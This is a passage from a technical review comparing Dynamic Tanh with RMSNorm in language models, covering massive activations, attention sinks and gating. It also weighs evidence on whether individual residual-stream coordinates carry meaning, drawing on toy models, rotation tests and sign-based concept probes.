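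With DyT and α = 0.2, an ordinary coordinate of 1 becomes about 0.2, however large the outlier coordinate is. The table shows the output for an ordinary coordinate before any gain is applied.

| Large coordinate | RMSNorm | DyT, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The outlier can work as a volume control only if it doesn't dominate the input to the block that follows. RMSNorm turns the coordinate of 1,000 into 63.9, which is still far larger than anything else in the vector, but the gain can then reduce it. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found one coordinate, number 304, that was large for nearly all tokens. Its gain fell as low as 0.004 in one layer, while most other gains stayed close to 1. A gain of 0.004 would reduce the 63.9 in the example to 0.26, so the coordinate would still determine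 the divisor but contribute little to the block's input.

The paper also gives a bound on the size of the block's input. Let r be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, γ_max the largest gain, and ε the outlier's gain divided by γ_max. Then

rms(output) ≤ γ_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

After normalization, the coordinates have a mean square of 1. The outlier contributes a fraction r² of this, and the other coordinates contribute 1 − r². The gains multiply the outlier's part by at most ε²γ_max² and the rest by at most γ_max², which proves the bound. In the example, r is 0.998, so with ε = 0.004 and γ_max = 1 the output's root mean square is at most 0.064. When ε is small, a larger outlier lowers the bound.

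An experiment that multiplied each coordinate by an extra learned factor just before RMSNorm supports this account. If a network needs a large value only for the divisor, the factor can produce it while the coordinate in the residual stream stays small. In a 2B model with a gate in its attention blocks, the factor lowered the peak from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. The 24.6B model learned to enlarge one coordinate before the normalization, with a factor of 7.19, and shrink it afterwards, with a gain of 0.06.

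### Attention sinks without massive activations

An attention sink is a token, usually the first one, that receives a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its content. Massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace how they lead to attention sinks in standard models.

The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early MLP block amplifies strongly, and the MLP then writes huge values to a few coordinates. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced such values when placed first.

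RMSNorm turns these tokens into almost identical vectors. In the example above, the large coordinate supplies 99.6% of the squared length after normalization (again before the gain), so the token's other coordinates contribute very little to the block's input. The token's key, which attention compares with other tokens' queries, is then nearly the same in every text. A head can learn to attend to such a token when there is no useful information to retrieve.

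DyT can't turn one large coordinate into a vector dominated by that coordinate. With α = 0.2, the large coordinate becomes 1 and the others become 0.2 each, so the large one supplies only 0.6% of the squared length. If attention sinks depended on massive activations, DyT should have removed the sinks.

Attention sinks persisted when DyT replaced RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the attention on average. By this measure, 61% of heads had a sink with DyT and 46% with RMSNorm. Owen and colleagues also found that attention stayed concentrated with DyT, but less strongly. They judged this from maps of average attention on a single short sentence, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

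Sinks therefore do not require massive activations. Park and colleagues also found that models trained with Muon can have sinks without outliers. It is less clear how DyT models form their sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues mention "alternative strategies" but do not identify them.

Under the formula, the first token could hold moderately large values in a fixed pattern over many coordinates. If 100 coordinates saturated, their combined length after the tanh would be 10, compared with about 12.6 for all the other coordinates in the example. A key matrix could easily detect a pattern of that strength, and no value in the stream would have to exceed about 15. Saturation favours this spreading in theory, but no published measurement shows that it happens here.

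### Does training need the outliers?

Qiu and colleagues call rescaling by outliers essential. Their DyT model ended with a loss 0.252 higher than their RMSNorm model (their table lists 0.259), so it gave the correct token about 22% less probability. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their DyT model had slightly lower perplexity than their RMSNorm model. In the 1B models, DyT lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Owen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by also rescaling the weights during training to control their variance, and the peak activation stayed at 45. But the same method raised the RMSNorm model's accuracy to 52.5%, so DyT still trailed by 2.2 points when both models used it.

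Differences in tuning may explain much of the disagreement. The 7B models used a learning rate of 0.0003, which is below the highest rate at which the 2B DyT model trained. Doubling it improved the 7B RMSNorm model's perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0, so DyT lost little by training at a low rate. The 2B RMSNorm model used a rate of 0.0043, at which DyT without gates could not train. Qiu and colleagues report searching over learning rates for DyT but not over the starting value of α, to which language models are sensitive. Their result shows that DyT can fail badly under a training recipe designed for RMSNorm, but it doesn't show that the missing outliers caused the failure.

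They also ran a more direct test, limiting the outliers while keeping RMSNorm. Training diverged when they clipped the residual stream's values at 100 or below, and clipping at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. But clipping both weakens the outliers' effect on RMSNorm's scaling and stops gradients from passing back through the clipped coordinates, so earlier blocks get no signal about those coordinates from later ones.

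Adding a gate to the attention block let training finish even with a limit of 10, with a loss only 0.003 above that of the unclipped model. The gate multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. So blocked gradients alone don't make training diverge. Networks evidently rely on large values most when attention has no other way to reduce its output.

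Gates also helped DyT:

| 2B model | Learning rate | Peak | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| RMSNorm, both gates | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT, attention gate | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| DyT, both gates | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

The second gate follows each normalization or DyT layer. A small network takes the layer's whole output and computes a factor between 0 and 1 for every coordinate. This lets coordinates influence one another, as they do under normalization but not under DyT alone. With both gates, DyT came within 0.005 of the ordinary RMSNorm model. Part of this gain may come from the higher learning rate that the gates allowed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

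The results for RMSNorm with both gates also narrow the claim, since that model had a much lower peak and a lower loss than the ungated one. If Qiu and colleagues are right, a network needs some way to rescale, and outliers are just the way the standard design provides. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a compatible result at 7B, where one gate per attention head reduced the peak to 186 and the share of heads with sinks to 6.4% without changing perplexity.

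The 7B DyT model is harder to explain this way because it did well without a gate. It may have rescaled through the softmax instead. If a head gives 80% of its attention to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, the contribution of all other tokens shrinks to a fifth of what it would be without the sink. DyT leaves the softmax in place, and the 7B model had more sinks than its RMSNorm counterpart. Qiu and colleagues list their ungated DyT model as having no rescaling in attention, but they describe replacing only the normalization layers, so that model could presumably also have rescaled through the softmax.

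### What finished models lose without them

The original 2024 work on massive activations described them as "indispensable bias terms", because their values barely depend on the input. Owen and colleagues tested this on a wider range of trained models by setting the massive activations to zero where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to almost 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 30.4 to 30.6 in GPT-2 and from 6.1 to 6.2 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Replacing the activations with their average values left perplexity on this text practically unchanged in all these models.

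So some networks depend on massive activations and others hardly do. The researchers could not identify a clear sign that separates the two groups. Such a test also can't show whether training needs massive activations. Many later computations in LLaMA-2-7B may depend on a constant that another network would have stored elsewhere, such as in a bias. The DyT models show that training can produce a working language model with much lower activation peaks.

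### Competing explanations of the outliers

Published explanations of massive activations partly address different questions. One is which part of the network produces them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point to SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of activations. If both sets pick up the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. But massive activations also appear without SwiGLU. The peak was 3,369 with an ordinary MLP and 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where the values built up gradually over several layers.

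That team thinks the pre-norm design is the main cause because it lets large values accumulate on the skip path. Adding a second RMSNorm at the output of each block lowered the peak to 520 and improved perplexity to 9.8. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations first emerge in one layer, and attributes them jointly to that layer's RMSNorm and MLP parameters.

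Papers give different reasons why training keeps these values. Qiu and colleagues say the values rescale the other coordinates. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that massive activations and sinks together keep attention from mixing the tokens' information too much. In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute the values to the softmax, which forces every head to attend to something. They studied models that also use a softmax to combine the outputs of earlier layers. Replacing both softmaxes with softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues also used, cut the peak value in LLaMA-3.2-1B from 84 to 13.

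Several of these explanations could account for the lower peaks under DyT. Without the shared divisor, a single outlier can no longer shrink the other coordinates or make a token's vector nearly constant. Saturation also leaves little benefit from making a large coordinate larger. The published experiments don't separate these effects. The high share of heads with attention sinks rules out only the idea that sinks require massive activations.

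None of these explanations accounts for why large values lie along the coordinate axes. Adam remains the main suspected cause, and all the DyT models measured here were trained with it.

### Lower peaks and privileged coordinates

DyT's architecture singles out the axes more than RMSNorm's does, since signed permutations are the only orthogonal transformations of the stream that commute with elementwise tanh. Yet DyT's largest activations are smaller. If the tails were also lighter across the stream, the coordinates would be more privileged by architecture but less privileged statistically. The measurements suggest this but don't establish it, because peak size is a poor guide to average kurtosis.

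The figures for the 1B models are consistent with a wide range of average kurtosis. Suppose a token has one coordinate at 47 and the other 2,047 follow a bell curve with a median absolute value of 1.8, which gives it a kurtosis of about 38. If every token looks like this, the average is also 38, and the model has a pronounced outlier dimension. If only the first token of each 2,048-token text looks like this and the others have a kurtosis of 3, the average is 3.02.

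The same calculation for the RMSNorm model, with one coordinate at 1,416 and a median of 0.8, gives a kurtosis of about 2,040 for that token. If no other token in the text is unusual, the average kurtosis is only 4.0. Judging from the peaks alone, the DyT model's average kurtosis could therefore be either lower or much higher than the RMSNorm model's.

This problem occurs in existing models. Qwen3-Next, a large language model with gated attention, has a peak of only 38.5, yet Qiu and colleagues found that its coordinate 1,572 is consistently larger than all the others across tokens. Luo and colleagues report a peak of 38 and an average kurtosis of 39 for one of their versions of Phi-4, and a peak of 25 and a kurtosis of 4 for another. The DyT peaks of 47, 73 and 153 are all higher than these.

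None of the three DyT studies reports kurtosis or counts outlier dimensions in its DyT models. Qiu and colleagues come closest by studying "residual sinks", their name for fixed coordinates that stay large across most tokens. They state that replacing normalization with an elementwise function reduces these sinks, but their evidence is the drop in the peak from 6,000 to 73, and a few values on the first token can set that peak in a standard model. Their maps of individual coordinates cover models with RMSNorm and its variants, not DyT.

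## Do residual coordinates carry meaning, and does an elementwise function make them do so?

The lower peaks in DyT models don't show whether individual coordinates carry meaning, because a coordinate with ordinary statistics can carry a feature and one with huge values can carry almost no meaning. In small networks, an elementwise function can pull activations towards the coordinate axes. In language models without such a function on the residual stream, single coordinates carry slightly more meaning than random mixtures of them. No published study appears to connect these two findings by comparing the coordinates of a DyT model with those of a matching RMSNorm model.

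### A hidden layer with and without ReLU

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to reconstruct artificial features from a hidden layer with fewer units than features. In the basic version, the hidden vector is h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of the features, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b). No function acts on h one unit at a time, so we can rotate h and adjust the weights without changing the output. A single hidden unit therefore holds an arbitrary mixture of features.

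They then applied ReLU to the hidden layer too, so that h = ReLU(Wx). After training, some hidden units responded to only one feature and others to several. When features were sparser, more units responded to several, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. The elementwise function made some individual units interpretable, but the number depended on how sparse the features were.

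ReLU is not a close stand-in for DyT's tanh, because it sets every negative value to zero, however small, whereas tanh hardly changes small values. DyT's pressure towards alignment could therefore be much weaker than ReLU's, especially if α keeps most coordinates in the range where tanh is nearly linear.

### Moving the axes of a tanh

Bird tested tanh itself, and he separated its effect from everything else that depends on the stored coordinates. The idea is to choose perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_n of length one that are not the coordinate axes, and apply the tanh along those:

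σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

If the bᵢ are the coordinate axes, this is the usual elementwise tanh. If the bᵢ are other directions and a trained network's activations gather around them, the function is the cause. If the activations gather around the coordinate axes instead, something else is the cause.

He built such functions into autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short hidden vector and then reconstruct it. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs), and the hidden vectors had 10 or 24 entries. He trained the networks using SGD with momentum, Gaussian starting weights and no normalization, so only the tanh favoured particular directions.

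In the smaller autoencoders, no tanh acts before the hidden vector. A tanh there would squash the activations into a cube, so their distribution would depend on the axes even without any learning. Like the residual stream of a DyT model, the hidden vector is unbounded when it reaches the tanh.

Bird's Spotlight Resonance Method rotates a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by two of the preferred directions. It measures the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle, then repeats this for every pair of directions. If activations lie along the preferred directions, the fraction peaks every 90 degrees, when the cone points along one of them. If activations lie away from those directions, the peaks fall between them.

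In the main test, the cone included everything within 26 degrees of its centre. With 24 hidden units, a random direction has less than one chance in a billion of falling into such a cone. The counts were very low at every angle before training but peaked at the tanh's preferred directions afterwards.

As a control, Bird measured one trained network, with 10 hidden units, using planes from three different bases. Planes from a random basis gave no signal, planes from the stored axes gave one small peak that didn't repeat at right angles, and planes from the tanh's own basis gave a clear oscillation. This is good causal evidence that a tanh can determine where activations gather.

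It is weaker evidence about meaning. In some planes, about 90% of the images fell in the peak, within 26 degrees of the same direction. That direction therefore behaves more like a constant and carries little information about which image the network received.

Bird also looked for meaning directly by splitting the images into classes. In a large CIFAR network, values along one preferred direction were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and trucks. He interprets this direction as a detector of sky and water. Another seemed to separate vehicles from pets. He picked these examples by hand, calls the interpretations subjective, and found other directions with no such pattern.

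The activations did not always align with the preferred directions. In some larger autoencoders he had to widen the cone to 37 degrees or more to see a signal, and a few planes had peaks between the preferred directions. He also tried functions with n + 1 evenly spaced directions instead of n perpendicular axes. Activations were less dense near those directions in all the small networks but denser near them in the large ones.

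He tentatively attributes this to capacity. Ten coordinates give 20 axis directions, counting both signs, but 1,024 diagonal directions, in which all the coordinates have the same magnitude. A network that needs many distinct directions might therefore use the diagonals, despite the greater interference. The symmetry argument for DyT also allowed for either the axes or the diagonals.

### How far these networks are from a language model

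In Bird's autoencoders the tanh has to supply all the nonlinearity, so the task depends heavily on its curvature. A DyT transformer also has the softmax in attention and the elementwise functions in its MLPs. If these supplied most of the nonlinearity, the stream could stay in the nearly linear range of the tanh, and the tanh would then do little to make the residual coordinates carry meaning.

A language model's stream is also far wider than the autoencoders', with thousands of coordinates, so features can also avoid much of the interference by spreading thinly across them. The autoencoders have no skip path, whereas in a DyT transformer dozens of tanh layers read the same stream. That could strengthen the pressure towards alignment, because a feature on one axis would avoid interference at every layer. Finally, Bird avoided Adam so that the optimiser wouldn't favour the stored axes, but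 language models normally train with it.

### Testing coordinates against random rotations

To show that a language model's coordinates carry meaning, we have to show that they respond to interpretable properties more than a rotated set of coordinates does. Finding a few that respond isn't enough, because among thousands of coordinates a few will do so by chance, and so will a few random directions.

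That comparison comes from *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, none of which uses DyT. Nine are transformers from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, and three are Mamba models, which carry a running state instead of using attention.

Their first test asks whether independently trained models use similar coordinates. They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the stream over the tokens of each sentence, which gave each coordinate one value per sentence. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, ignoring the sign. They chose these pairs on 60% of the sentences and measured the correlation on a separate 20%. They then repeated the matching ten times, each time after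 rotating one model's stream by a different random orthogonal matrix.

If the coordinates are arbitrary, rotating them should not change the score. Even then, the rotated score is well above zero, because one of the hundreds of axes will correlate with almost any target.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) was positive in all 12 pairs of models, each of which included Pythia-160M. The effect is tiny but very consistent, with shared variance falling from about 7% to about 6%. Pairing Pythia-160M with another Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed gave a higher correlation (0.30), but rotation lowered it by about the same amount.

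The second test replaces the other model's coordinates with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and the third replaces them with properties of language. For the third test, the models did tasks such as judging whether made-up words had the right ending or processing words that people had rated for pleasantness.

| Target | Original minus rotated correlation | Positive in |
|---|---|---|
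| Coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
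| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

Outliers could distort such a comparison. If a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, they dominate every rotated axis, making the rotated axes poorer targets for a purely statistical reason. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each text, whose huge values had inflated their results. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, but this protects against the problem only if they did it before the rotation. The order of their description suggests they did, but they don't say so.

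Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They rescaled the coordinates, fitted a linear formula that predicts each language property from all of them at once, and computed the kurtosis of the formula's weights, which is high if a few weights are much larger in magnitude than the rest. The kurtosis was higher with the original coordinates than with rotated ones in every model, for both yes-or-no properties and ratings. Information about these properties is therefore more concentrated on single coordinates than expected by chance.

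### How much better a chosen basis can do

The original coordinates are still far from the best possible. De Varda and colleagues trained a single rotation to maximize the match with all the language properties together, which raised the correlations to between 0.58 and 0.78. They therefore call the original coordinates "partially canonical", meaning better than random but much worse than optimal.

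For the language properties, however, the optimum is easy to reach. The targets consist of 23 numbers and every model has at least 768 coordinates, so a rotation has room to give each target a good axis of its own. The high scores mostly show that the stream represents these properties linearly. They don't show that another basis would align all of a model's features with axes, which is impossible if the model has more features than coordinates.

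De Varda and colleagues cite earlier work that applied the same matching method to convolutional vision networks, whose original coordinates scored much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. They suggest that language may force a network to reuse the same units for many purposes. An elementwise function could also contribute, since convolutional networks apply one to most of their units and a standard transformer applies none to its residual stream. The two groups of networks also differ in data, task and architecture, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what DyT might do.

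### The advantage grows during training

De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original coordinates had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, indistinguishable from zero. After 143,000 steps, the average advantage was 0.014, and it had grown at every model size. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens.

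So most of the advantage comes from training and appears late. Verma's and Abouzeid's DyT models were trained on at most about a billion tokens, which may be too few for such an effect to appear unless the tanh speeds it up.

Adam is again a possible cause. De Varda and colleagues suggest it could act through the weights that connect MLP neurons to residual coordinates, since it adjusts each weight separately. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may take on their meaning, and neurons in different models can resemble each other. They haven't tested this. In a DyT model, the tanh would give the coordinate another reason to carry meaning, because it would also process that coordinate separately from the others when the next block reads it.

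### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make much larger claims for single coordinates in *The Signs Were Always There*. Their method, "Bag of Dims", keeps only the sign of each residual coordinate. They tested it on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all with ordinary normalization.

To find a concept such as "animals", they start from 50 hand-picked tokens. They pass every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and record the signs of its coordinates at a chosen layer. They keep the coordinates whose sign best separates the 50 tokens from the rest. Any other token's score is the fraction of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

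For 175 concepts, this score separated the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly. The average AUC was above 0.998 in all four models. (AUC is the probability that a random token from the concept scores higher than a random other token.) In a separate test on Gemma 3-4B, the average AUC was 0.990 on tokens that had not been used to choose the coordinates.

The signs also affect the output. When Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every coordinate of the final vector with 1 or −1 according to its sign, the models kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy at placing the right token among the top five. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero. Flipping a concept's signs inside the running model lowered the scores of its tokens, but only when they flipped about 200 to 500 coordinates together.

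They conclude that individual dimensions act as "binary registers" that an observer can read one at a time. Their controls include random sets of tokens, shuffled signs and untrained models. In two untrained models the method found none of the 175 concepts, and in a third it found 11, so the structure comes from training. But none of these controls rotates the stream, so we can't tell whether the signs of the stored coordinates are special.

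### Signs in a random basis

Most of these results would also hold in a random basis. Take two vectors at an angle θ. On a randomly chosen axis, their coordinates have the same sign with probability

P(same sign) = 1 − θ/180°

Only the axis's projection onto the plane of the two vectors affects the signs of their coordinates along it, and that projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. The signs differ when the projection falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, which together cover 2θ of the 360 degrees.

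The share of signs on which two vectors agree therefore reflects the angle between them in any basis. With 2,560 coordinates, the width of Qwen 3.5-4B, two unrelated vectors at 90 degrees agree on about 50% of their signs, and two vectors at 60 degrees agree on about 67%. These figures vary by chance by about 1 percentage point. If the tokens of a concept point in similar directions, their signs will agree more often than those of unrelated vectors, whether or not any coordinate has a meaning of its own.

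The same is true of replacing coordinates with their signs. After a random rotation, a vector's coordinates approximately follow a bell curve, so the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original. The output layer still receives most of the original direction, which helps explain why many predictions survive. Shuffling the signs destroys the predictions because it produces a nearly perpendicular vector in any basis.

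Nalagatla and colleagues also repeated their search on the attention keys and values, and again detected every concept. They infer that the key and value matrices preserve the alignment with the axes. But these matrices can mix all the residual coordinates, and the architecture doesn't privilege any basis for the values either. A simpler explanation is that the search works in any basis, although Adam could have favoured the stored axes in the keys and values too.

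They also applied the method to the toy model without ReLU on its hidden layer. The signs identified 88% to 100% of the features the model had stored, exactly as many as projecting onto each feature's own direction. Since we can rotate that hidden layer freely, reading features from signs doesn't require privileged coordinates.

The paper also argues from a comparison of two trained classifiers. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, separated concepts as well as a small neural network did, although the network could combine coordinates in more complicated ways. This shows that a linear rule is enough, but not that the axes matter, because any weighted sum of the coordinates can also be written as a weighted sum of rotated coordinates.

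The performance of single coordinates is the best candidate for a real effect of the stored basis. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best coordinate for a concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, while even high scores for random sets of 50 tokens were only about 0.65. But a rotated stream would also offer thousands of axes, some of which would suit any given concept. The results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that the stored coordinates would keep only a small advantage.

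### Do different training runs choose the same axes?

If an elementwise function favours one arrangement of features, networks trained from different random seeds might find the same one. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this in image networks in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They paired the units of two networks to maximize the total correlation between paired units. The match between networks trained from different seeds was far from perfect, and it hardly improved when they made a ResNet-20 up to 32 times as wide. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

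Yet each network depended on its own axes. Brown and colleagues randomly rotated the input to the elementwise function in one layer of a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They froze that layer and retrained the later ones, but this did not recover the lost accuracy. The rotated layers were about as useful as untrained layers with random weights. A network with elementwise functions can therefore depend on its axes even if those axes represent different things in each run.

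This is compatible with the small shared advantage in language models. Brown and colleagues measured how well units match, without comparing them to a rotated version, while de Varda and colleagues measured how much the match falls when the coordinates are rotated. In the Pythia models above the smallest size, the match between seeds peaked early in training, fell and then partly recovered, while the advantage over rotated coordinates slowly grew.

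When two networks shared the same frozen first two blocks, their later layers matched much better. This happened in both ConvNeXts and ViTs, which have skip paths. Brown and colleagues suggest that the skip path may carry the basis of the early layers through the network. Models that share an embedding could therefore have matching coordinates for reasons unrelated to DyT.

For standard transformers, recent work treats the residual streams of different runs as rotated versions of each other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns the residual streams of two independently trained models with one orthogonal matrix, and their MLP neurons with permutations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream, except in directions that shared input or output weights hold in place.

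*Contravariance Theory* argues that, under its assumptions, a hard enough task forces the MLP neurons of two networks to match and similarly constrains their attention heads. Such a task doesn't force their residual coordinates to match, because changing the basis of one network's residual stream gives another network that performs equally well, however hard the task is.

This argument is about which solutions exist, not which ones training finds, so it is compatible with the small advantage in real models. De Varda and colleagues note that the theory doesn't predict their result, which is one reason they consider Adam as a possible cause.

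The argument does not carry over to DyT. If two DyT models match exactly under a linear map, both before and after the tanh, they must match coordinate by coordinate. But trained models match only approximately, and if the tanh is nearly linear, a rotated stream would work almost as well. In Brown and colleagues' image networks, separate runs also reached different solutions even though elementwise functions ruled out rotations.

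### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared DyT and RMSNorm models on how closely their features align with the axes, how well their coordinates agree across seeds, or which directions sparse autoencoders find in them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions so that only a few are active for any token, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features. If DyT aligned features with the axes, more of each direction's length should lie in a few coordinates than in an RMSNorm model.

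*SCALAR* comes closest to testing whether DyT's tanh moves features towards the axes, since it used DyT in work on sparse autoencoders. But it chose DyT only for its simpler Jacobian, and it compared kinds of sparse autoencoder rather than kinds of normalization.

Testing whether the tanh in DyT makes residual coordinates meaningful requires comparing models with and without it. Finding meaningful coordinates in a DyT model would not show that the tanh caused them, because models without it already have them to a small degree.
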